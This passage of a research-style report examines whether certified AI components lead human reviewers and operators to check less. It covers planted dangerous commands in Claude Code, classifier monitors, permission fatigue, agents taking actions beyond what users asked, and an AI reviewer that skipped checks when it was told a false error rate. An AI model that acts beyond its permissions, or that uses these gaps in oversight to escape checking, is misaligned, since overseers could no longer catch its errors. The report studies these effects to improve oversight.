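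The wording had no significant direct effect on whether people intended to wash their hands less or keep less distance, but the experiment could have missed a small effect. Among people who saw no risk, 10.3 percent intended to wash their hands less often, compared with 4.0 percent of the others. If the word "immunity" led an extra 9.3 percent of people to see no risk, and they then answered like the rest of that group, the share intending to wash less would rise by only about 0.6 percentage points, which an experiment of this size could not detect. The people who saw no risk may also have been more careless to begin with.

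Almost a fifth of the "immunity" group still saw no risk despite a general disclaimer. A more specific one may work better. In *A call for caution regarding infection-acquired COVID-19 immunity*, Green, Biddlestone and Douglas (2021) recruited about 1,700 people on Reddit. Three groups imagined that they had recovered from COVID-19 and read about immunity passports. One of the three also read confident statements about immunity, and another read cautious ones, for example that a second infection remained possible. A control group had nothing to imagine or read.

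| Group | Intention to keep distance (1 to 5) | Intention to cover face (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.98 | 4.40 |
| Passport | 3.70 | 4.08 |
| Passport and confident statements | 3.61 | 4.10 |
| Passport and cautious statements | 4.01 | 4.39 |

Comparing the other groups with the control group doesn't isolate the passport's effect, because the control group also differed in not imagining having recovered. But the second and fourth groups differed only in the cautious statements, which brought intentions back to the control group's level. This is good evidence that an explicit warning can remove the response, at least in what people say they will do.

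However, the warning was stronger than a list of assumptions. Participants read that recovered people were still likely to spread the virus, which undermines the idea of the passport. The equivalent for the robot would be a notice that the proof may not protect the people around it. A supplier is more likely to print "valid for walking speeds up to 1.6 m/s", and nobody has tested whether a line like that changes how safe people feel. A worker who has never measured a walking speed may find "do not run near this robot" more useful.

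### The people who buy the proof

All these experiments tested the general public, to whom a certificate is unfamiliar and often irrelevant. Tausch and colleagues suggest that professionals who buy such systems for banks may react more strongly because they understand the value of verification. That is plausible, but expertise could also weaken the reaction, because an engineer can read the certificate's assumptions and see where they fail.

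For integrators, the available evidence is case histories. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) review past disasters for lessons about AI. They warn that accepting a claim, especially a manufacturer's, that a component will rarely fail gives "a false sense of control". Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the parts can interact in dangerous ways.

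Kroll and colleagues give the Boeing 737 MAX as one example. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker aircraft. The subsystem worked differently in the MAX in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about, and fatal accidents followed. This closely resembles an integrator reusing a proof after its assumptions have stopped being true. But the subsystem came with a good record rather than a proof, and Kroll and colleagues attribute Boeing's conduct to business pressure, so the company may have wanted the argument to be accepted without feeling any safer itself.

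## Do people gain by taking more risk with a certified AI component, and are they free to?

Boeing had a business reason to rely on its subsystem's good record, and most people who work with AI systems have a similar reason. An operator can finish sooner by checking an AI system's work less, and can also hand over more decisions or give the system harder tasks. An integrator can leave out a backup sensor, and a developer can release a system to more people.

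The ratings in the table are judgments. Motivation is high if people gain a lot by relying more on the component, and control is high if little stops them from doing so.

| | What they can gain | What holds them back | Motivation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End users | Time and convenience | The product's own limits | Medium | High |
| Operators | Less checking, more decisions handed over, harder tasks | Mandatory review, limits on what the system can access, liability | High | High for their own attention, low for actions the system blocks |
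| Integrators | Fewer tests and backup parts | Contracts, product rules, liability | High | Medium |
| Developers | Wider release, more capable systems | Their own policies, regulators, fear of a disaster | High | High |

The measurements relevant to these ratings come from AI systems without proofs, mostly coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer.

### Why it pays to check less

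Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely these people checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of a mistake. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 22 of 63 people who had briefly used an AI tool for literature reviews would accept its summaries without checking them. Participants who expected to save more time were more willing to do so (a correlation of 0.30), though people who liked the tool may have answered both questions favorably. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people also rely on an AI more when checking its output takes more effort.

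Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much a sensible person would check. An AI's draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, the worker needs m minutes on average to find it, and the chance of still missing it after t minutes is e^(−t/m). Repairing an error takes r minutes, and an error that slips through costs c minutes later. The worker's expected cost is

t + q × [(1 − e^(−t/m)) × r + e^(−t/m) × c]

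and it is lowest when

q × e^(−t/m) = m/(c − r).

The left side is the share of drafts that go out with an error, and the right side doesn't contain q. A better AI therefore leaves that share unchanged, much as a safer road left the hourly accident loss unchanged for Janssen's participants.

Lijo's figures are 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 if it slips through. If the AI makes an error in 10 percent of drafts, the worker should check each draft for 12.3 minutes, and 0.85 percent go out with an error. If the AI improves to 5 percent, the worker should check for 8.9 minutes, and 0.85 percent still go out with an error. If the worker had kept checking for 12.3 minutes, that share would have fallen to 0.42 percent, so f is −1. The worker should stop checking only when the AI errs in fewer than 0.85 percent of drafts, and from then on readers benefit from any further improvement.

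The same model can be applied to a certificate. Suppose an AI drafts financial reports, and half of its faulty drafts contain a wrong total while the other half contain a figure copied from the wrong source. A new component provably adds up every total correctly. The error rate drops from 10 to 5 percent, and the worker cuts checking to 8.9 minutes. Wrong totals disappear, but the share of reports that go out with a miscopied figure doubles, from 0.42 to 0.85 percent. The worker has understood the certificate perfectly. (This assumes that a single search finds both kinds of error equally well.)

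A worker who misunderstands the error rate does much worse. If the worker believes the rate is 1 percent when it is really 10 percent, checking time drops to under a minute and 8.5 percent of drafts go out with an error.

Liability affects c, because workers consider only the losses they bear themselves. If customers bear most of the damage and the worker loses just 60 minutes to an error, checking is worthwhile for the worker only if the AI errs in more than 10 percent of drafts. This moral hazard would make people check less with or without a certificate.

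Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, which checked company figures that another AI had drafted. The drafting AI's true error rate was 30 percent. When Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3 percent, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the final reports contained a wrong figure. When Lijo gave the true rate, none of the final reports did. A warning to treat the claimed rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

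The reviewer's instructions stated the cost of a check and of a missed error, so it may mainly have calculated from those figures, and people may behave differently. But it almost always checked either everything or nothing, whereas the model predicts that checking declines gradually as a component improves. If other checkers behave like the reviewer, a modest improvement in a component could end checking altogether.

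### How checking changes with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8 percent in their later ones. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

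Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, but they had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the study. The drop in comments doesn't show which explanation is right, because reviewers have less to say about changes they approve. Yu and colleagues also found that approval followed reviewers' experience more closely than the calendar date, which is evidence against improvements in the agents as the cause. But reviewers gain experience over time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Approval fell among 28 percent of the reviewers.

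Researchers can avoid this problem by planting an error, because they then know what the reviewer should have done. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such an experiment with the company's own coding agent, Claude Code, which normally asks for permission before it runs a command. During a coding session, researchers replaced one of these requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of such commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

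This is the clearest measurement of declining attention, though the testers were not working on their own code and a wrong approval had no consequences for them. Anthropic also sells the automated check it compared the testers with. The decline is not risk compensation, because nothing had made the testers safer. They had seen many harmless requests, and reading each one takes effort.

People approve 97 percent of AI agents' requests for permission in ordinary use, according to Anthropic. Many people switch the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports, 80 of which involve actions that users had let an agent take without asking. These users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session.

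Experienced users let the agent do more without approval. The Decoder reports that in an Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. Blockchain News reports that the share is above 40 percent by 750 sessions, but that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to watch and step in instead of approving actions in advance. This may be no less safe, given how little the testers caught by approving each command. But people who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from beginners in other ways, or give the agent harder tasks.

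One experiment comes closer to testing for risk compensation because it varied the protection. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved every action individually. Others first wrote rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, each set to "allow", "ask" or "never".

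People with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than people using the other design. The rules themselves let few of these actions through, because participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. People personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that whatever reached them was probably fine. But the two designs differed in several ways, and Yan did not test those differences separately.

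In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 64.9 percent of 239 code reviewers reported less initial trust in AI-written changes than in human ones, and 10.9 percent reported more. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that people check a chatbot's answers out of routine, whatever they think of the chatbot. A certificate that made such people more trusting would not change how much they check.

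### What a monitor leaves free

Hedlund's control condition is about whether people are free to change their behavior, and a runtime monitor tightly restricts only the machine. With a monitor on the office's payment agent, the operator can still approve 400 payments a day instead of 200, or answer email while the agent works.

Claude Code's auto mode is a working example, although it relies on a trained classifier rather than a proof. The classifier checks each action, blocks the risky ones and lets the rest run without asking. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on individual and team plans since August 14, 2026. In the experiment with planted commands, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053. The testers refused only six that it let through, so both checks together would have blocked 943. Operators who stop reading permission requests therefore give up very little protection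 against the dangers the classifier covers.

They may give up more protection against other mistakes. The classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, so it can miss a bad plan that an agent carries out through harmless commands. People do catch bad plans. Anthropic reports that they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 percent of single requests, though a plan gives them more to disagree with. Nobody has reported whether people read plans less carefully once auto mode is on. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

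Results from real use look favorable so far. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not requested, compared with 6.3 percent of those with manual approval. These figures include the effect of any change in users' behavior. But users chose their own mode, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

The monitor also changes how much code there is to review. Business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes, though busy teams may have been quicker to adopt it. For a reviewer with two hours a day, going from eight changes to ten cuts the time for each from 15 minutes to 12, even if the reviewer trusts the agent no more than before. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) proposes a theory, based on practitioners' comments rather than measurements, that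 a heavier load also makes people less motivated to review, while skepticism about AI code makes them review it more deeply.

Operators therefore have a strong motive to rely more on a certified component, and almost nothing stops them from paying less attention. Access limits restrict what can go wrong. An employer can make review compulsory to ensure that somebody clicks "approve", but the planted commands show that this may achieve little.

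### What European law will require of deployers

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organizations that use a high-risk AI system, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, they must report this and stop using it.

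None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a starting date of December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as ranking job applicants and assessing credit, and August 2, 2028, for AI in certain regulated products. Systems in use before these dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the duties on instructions and oversight stayed the same.

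The regulation also moved machinery to a part of the Act's product list where other EU rules mostly apply instead. The firm using the warehouse robots would therefore probably have no duties under Article 26.

Where the article does apply, it will restrict deployers only loosely. It explicitly leaves them free to organize their own resources for oversight, and it sets no minimum time per decision. A bank could appoint a well-trained supervisor and send that person 50 credit decisions a day or 500, although a court might eventually doubt that the supervisor had the necessary support. When companies still expected the duties to start in August 2026, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observed that teams tend to point to an organizational chart and assume that this is enough. Kroll and colleagues describe the same habit in earlier disasters, where organizations treated risk-management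 tasks as ends in themselves and lost sight of the risk.

The duty to follow instructions may matter more for certificates. A supplier could write a proof's assumptions into the instructions, for example that the component is only for payments in one currency. A deployer that ignored that assumption would then break the law as well as invalidate the guarantee.

### Are developers holding back?

A developer with safer components could release its systems more widely or build more capable ones. Trammell's example is training with human feedback, which makes AI systems more reliable and may have made some labs comfortable releasing more powerful ones. But in his model, a lab compensates strongly only if fear of a disaster is holding it back a lot.

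One reader of Trammell's 2024 post doubted that this was true of AI. The reader argued that if labs are already going about as fast as they can, safer components can't make them go much faster, so safety work simply reduces risk. Trammell agreed that labs were showing little restraint at the time, but expected more restraint once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks.

There is some evidence of restraint at one company. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in exploiting software flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class,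 Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*).

Anthropic held back, added safeguards and then deployed the model more widely, which seems to fit Trammell's model. But we don't know what Anthropic would have done without the safeguards. It might have released the model anyway because of competition, or because the selected organizations had had two months to fix their software.

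Wider release may also have been the purpose of the safeguards. If so, it would not count as behavioral adaptation, just as slowing down for a speed camera doesn't. Whether the release left the public safer is a separate question.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse got better. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

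The release pause is the best evidence for Trammell's condition, because Anthropic said what would end it. If the filters improve, more people will get a more capable model. The training delay looks much smaller. In their December 2026 response to the essay, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If that were the only restraint, safer components would give Anthropic little room to expand.

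These safeguards were all filters, routing rules and company policies, not formal proofs. A certificate for a component would affect such decisions only if it addressed the danger holding the developer back. If a lab withholds a model because it can break into computers, a proof that its payment module respects a spending limit gives the lab no reason to release it, but a proof that the model cannot reach the internet from a customer's system might give it one.

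Developers are therefore highly motivated to take more risk, but how much they would respond depends on how much they are holding back and why. They also have a lot of freedom, since Anthropic made each of these decisions itself and could reverse them.

A developer might also use its freedom to do less safety work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can backfire, while suitable standards for both can raise safety and performance above their levels without rules. Requiring certification of only the integrator's component resembles the first case if the developer then leaves safety to the integrator. However, no data show developers doing this.

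### When evidence makes developers more cautious

Safety work can also make developers more cautious. The reader who challenged Trammell pointed out that when everyone is cautious, the danger comes from whichever developer underestimates the risk most. Much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, which could restrain that developer.

Suppose three labs can each release a similar system, and each would do so if it put the chance of a serious accident below 5 percent. Their estimates are 2, 10 and 15 percent, so only the first lab would release. If they all run the same tests first, share the results and arrive at about 9 percent, none of them would release. If the tests pointed to 3 percent, all three would. Sharing evidence can therefore prevent a release when the most confident lab has underestimated the risk, but it can also lead to more releases when the other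 labs have overestimated it.

A formal certificate can provide evidence of this kind if the developer publishes the assumptions behind it. Rivals and regulators can then see that a proof covers spending limits but not hacking. A failed attempt at a proof may be even more informative, because it can reveal a case where the system breaks the rule. But a developer gains little by publishing failed attempts, and a customer who sees only successful certificates will judge the system too favorably.

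## How much adaptation would cancel the benefit of a certificate, and how could it be measured?

Nobody appears to have measured the feedback parameter for a certified AI component. *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?* (2025) described even end users' willingness to use formally verified products as unexplored. But arithmetic shows how much less carefully people would have to check to cancel the whole benefit.

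In an invented example, an AI system decides 1,000 insurance claims a day and gets 2 percent of them wrong. Reviewers catch 80 percent of the 20 errors, so 4 slip through. The supplier then adds a component that provably rules out one kind of error, which had made up half of the total. If reviewers still catch 80 percent of the remaining 10, 2 errors a day slip through. The other rows show what happens if reviewers catch a smaller share, or if the insurer also gives the system more claims.

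| | Claims a day | Errors | Share caught | Errors that slip through | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 20 | 80% | 4 | |
| After, same checking | 1,000 | 10 | 80% | 2 | 0 |
| Less checking | 1,000 | 10 | 70% | 3 | −0.5 |
| Less still | 1,000 | 10 | 60% | 4 | −1 |
| Even less | 1,000 | 10 | 50% | 5 | −1.5 |
| Less checking, more claims | 1,500 | 15 | 70% | 4.5 | −1.25 per day, −0.5 per claim |

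The certificate is true in every row because the proof doesn't cover what reviewers do. An auditor who rechecked the proof couldn't tell a day with two uncaught errors from a day with five.

In the last row, more wrong decisions go out each day than before, but each claim is less likely to be decided wrongly. The result therefore depends on whether errors are counted per day or per claim, as it did with Wilde's accidents per hour and per kilometer. It also depends on who used to handle the extra 500 claims. If clerks decided them and got 1 percent wrong, the old total was 9 wrong decisions a day, and the new figure of 4.5 is a clear improvement.

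### The break-even catch rate

Let c be the share of errors that reviewers caught before, r the share of errors that remain with the new component, and g the new number of decisions divided by the old. If N decisions a day contained errors at a rate q, then Nq(1 − c) errors slipped through. With the component and a new catch rate x, the number is gNrq(1 − x). The two are equal when

x = 1 − (1 − c)/(g × r).

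In the example, c is 0.8 and r is 0.5, so the break-even catch rate is 60 percent for 1,000 claims and about 73 percent for 1,500. Setting g to 1 gives the break-even rate per decision rather than per day. N and q cancel out, so the break-even rate doesn't depend on how common errors were at the start.

If a component halves the errors and the volume stays the same, the benefit is gone once reviewers miss twice as large a share as before. A very good team that used to catch 95 percent of errors loses the whole gain by slipping to 90. For poor reviewers, such a doubling may be impossible. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, 4 of which contained errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according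 to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). If the insurer's reviewers caught 30 percent, 14 of the 20 daily errors would slip through at first. With the component, there would be only 10 errors to catch, so fewer would slip through even if everyone stopped checking. Only a higher volume could then cancel the gain.

The same is true of a very effective component. If it removed nine-tenths of the errors, 2 a day would remain even with no review, still fewer than the original 4.

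For a component that halves errors, Evans's formula simplifies to

f = 1 − g × (share missed after)/(share missed before).

If reviewers responded as strongly as drivers respond to sharp bends in Elvik's work, with an f of −0.7, they would catch 66 percent. Reviewers who behaved as in Lijo's model would catch 60 percent, because that model holds constant the share of decisions that go out wrong. f can also be positive. Reviewers who no longer need to look for one kind of mistake could spend the time on the others, and if they then caught 85 percent, f would be 0.25.

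### Why a lower catch rate can mislead

A component can lower reviewers' catch rate by removing the easy errors, and an insurer that installs one might mistake the drop for carelessness. Suppose the component prevents 10 of every 20 errors, and reviewers had always caught 95 percent of those 10 and 65 percent of the rest, which averages 80. Afterward, they catch 65 percent of the remaining errors without having changed anything, and the number that slip through falls from 4 to 3.5. Someone who had expected it to fall to 2 would report an f of −0.75, when f is zero and the engineering effect was smaller than expected.

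People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and harmless ones. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51 percent of the cancerous cells, and they missed a smaller share when such cells were more common. A component that halves the errors could therefore reduce the share that reviewers catch, even if they never heard of a certificate. This would count as behavioral adaptation, but the reviewers need not feel any safer, so it isn't clearly risk compensation.

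A before-and-after comparison at one firm can't separate these causes, so measuring the effect of the certificate itself takes an experiment.

### An experiment with three groups

According to Pfafferott, the OECD expert group advised researchers to plan a study of adaptation before the measure is introduced, base it on a theory of behavior, and state in advance what the measure is for and how they expect people to adapt. The group also advised them to compare behavior in the field before and after the measure, with control groups, and to study the process of adaptation, the "black box" between the measure and the result.

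The closest precedent for applying this to certificates comes from HIV research. *Responding to Risk* (Godlonton, Munthali and Thornton, 2014) studied about 900 circumcised and 300 uncircumcised men in rural Malawi. Men in randomly chosen villages were told that circumcision partly protects against HIV. Nobody's protection changed, so any difference between villages came from the information. A year later, the circumcised men who had learned they were better protected took no more sexual risks than those who hadn't been told. The uncircumcised men who had learned they were at higher risk had sex about 26 percent less often.

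The insurer could do the equivalent by giving every team the same certified component and varying only what the reviewers learn about it. Suppose 24 teams of ten reviewers take part. For the first two months, they work with the old system while researchers record how they check. All teams then switch to the new component and are randomly assigned to three equal groups. The first group sees no certificate. The second sees a notice that the component is formally verified. The third sees the same notice with an explanation of which mistake the proof rules out, what it assumes, and that other mistakes are as common as before. The shorter notice should include neutral text to make it equally long, because extra reading could itself make people more careful.

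The researchers would write down their predictions first. Hedlund's conditions suggest that reviewers who see the plain certificate will catch fewer errors than those who see none, and that stating the certificate's limits will reduce the difference. They also suggest that the drop will be larger in teams with a quota.

The results below are invented to show how to read such a trial. They assume that all teams start at 80 percent, the component halves the number of errors of equal difficulty, and volume stays the same.

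| Group | Share caught after the switch | f |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate shown | 76% | −0.2 |
| Certificate | 68% | −0.6 |
| Certificate with limits | 75% | −0.25 |

The first group's −0.2 is the response to the component's performance, including how rarely it makes errors. The plain certificate accounts for a further −0.4, and stating the limits prevents most of that. A fourth group could read the same claim backed by test results instead of a proof, which would show whether people respond to formal verification in particular or to any assurance.

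There is good reason to expect the first group to respond. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 577 people that participants used an AI less after seeing it make more errors. Reviewers who see fewer errors may likewise take less care, as Janssen's uninformed participants did. The first group may also hear about the certificate. In Malawi, men in the villages without the information learned about circumcision and HIV during the year anyway, apparently from other sources such as the media. Both effects would shrink the difference between the groups, so the researchers should ask everyone at the end what they know about the certificate. Assigning whole teams rather than individuals, as Godlonton and colleagues did with villages, would at least prevent the notice from spreading within a team to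 people who weren't meant to see it.

The Malawi study also gives a reason to include the group that sees the limits. J-PAL's *Circumcision, Information, and HIV Prevention in Malawi* reports that men who received the information were more likely to believe, wrongly, that circumcision also lowers a woman's risk of infection, although the campaign had included no information about women's risk.

None of these groups shows what happens when people trust a component that isn't certified, and researchers can't honestly tell them that it is. In *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects*, Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues (2015) proposed a way around this problem for drug trials, which is to tell some participants that they have a high chance of receiving the real drug and others that they have a low chance, and then keep to those odds. Researchers could likewise tell some teams that they have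 a 90 percent chance of getting the certified component and others that they have a 10 percent chance. The teams that expected it but got the old component would show how much harm misplaced confidence does. Among six past antidepressant trials, Chassang and colleagues found that fewer people dropped out where the odds of getting the drug were higher, though those trials also differed in other ways.

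### What to measure

Researchers can measure the catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers catch, by planting errors, as Anthropic's researchers did with dangerous commands, if they withdraw the missed ones before any customer is affected. The number of errors reviewers report isn't enough to calculate this rate, because it also falls when reviewers stop looking. The planted errors should be of kinds the certificate doesn't rule out, and researchers should use the same set before and after the switch, so that any change in the catch rate comes from the reviewers rather than from a harder mix of errors.

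Planted errors can be too easy to find. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve AI models reviewed hardware designs and missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones in the same designs. People may not find artificial errors easier, but reusing mistakes the system has actually made would be safer. Easy errors could also hide adaptation, because a reviewer who barely looks would still find them.

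Every group has to get the same small number of planted errors. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, people labeled cell images for prizes, and an app immediately revealed the correct answers for some of the images. When half of these known images were cancerous instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images, where the true share hadn't changed, but they also raised more false alarms. So planting many errors could make reviewers more alert than usual. The researchers also need to count the correct decisions that reviewers reject, since someone who rejects everything catches every error.

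Adaptation is harder to detect with few planted errors. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 80 to 70 percent, each group needs about 290 planted errors if catches are independent. But some reviewers are more careful than others, so more are needed. If each reviewer sees 30 planted errors and 5 percent of the variation lies between reviewers, the number rises to about 710, or 24 reviewers per group. Similarities within teams would raise it further. Detecting a drop to 75 percent, which is an f of −0.25, would take nearly four times as many planted errors.

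Review time is easier to record, but a shorter review can mean either less care or a better tool, so researchers also need to measure the catch rate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people given a new display for checking an AI agent's work found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

Researchers could observe part of what the OECD group treated as a black box by logging which documents a reviewer consults. In Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer, 16 wrong figures got through, all in reviews where the reviewer never checked the line that exposed the mistake. Whenever it did check that line, it corrected the figure. If people behave the same way, the certificate makes them look less, but if they look and still approve the error, it has changed how they judge what they see. Researchers should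 also ask reviewers how likely they think an error is. In a trial in Senegal, *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, interviewers recorded both behavior and perceived risk without knowing which group each woman was in, and the same precaution would suit this trial.

Finally, the insurer has to let managers choose how many claims to hand over, or the trial can't detect a rise in volume. A pilot should also confirm that reviewers check enough for a drop to be detectable. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested whether trust signals change how AI assistants vet software. The assistants did any checking in only 8 of 1,344 trials with a signal and in none of the 384 without one, so the trials could not have shown a signal reducing checking.

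### Slow adaptation and a staggered rollout

A trial that lasts an afternoon would probably miss much of reviewers' adaptation. In *LeanSide* (2026), students used a system that formally verifies proofs written in ordinary language. When it marked a proof they doubted as verified, their confidence rose gradually, as they went through the steps and saw that the system had interpreted the proof correctly. Reviewers might likewise come to trust a certificate over months of finding nothing wrong. Dunn and Glidden (2015), in *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis*, make a related point about the HIV drug trial iPrEx. Its participants showed no risk compensation, but nobody yet knew how well the drug worked, and people respond to the protection they believe they have.

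Over many months, though, other things change too, such as staff, workloads and the AI system itself. A staggered rollout deals with this by starting teams at different times. PROUD, the British PrEP study, used the simplest version, giving 275 participants the drug immediately and 269 a year later. Dunn and Glidden therefore consider its first year the most robust evidence on risk compensation available at the time.

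The insurer could switch six randomly chosen teams to the new component after two months and six more every two months after that, with two teams from each wave in each certificate group. If the supplier updates the AI in the fifth month, the update reaches teams with and without the component on the same day, so researchers won't mistake its effect for adaptation. By the end of the tenth month, the first teams will have had the component for eight months and the last for two, so researchers can see whether the catch rate keeps falling with experience.

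For six months after the first switch, some teams still have the old system, so the whole response can be estimated. After that, only the differences between the certificate groups can be estimated. If adaptation takes longer than six months, the insurer would have to keep some teams on the old system for longer, which it may be reluctant to do when the new component prevents half of the errors.
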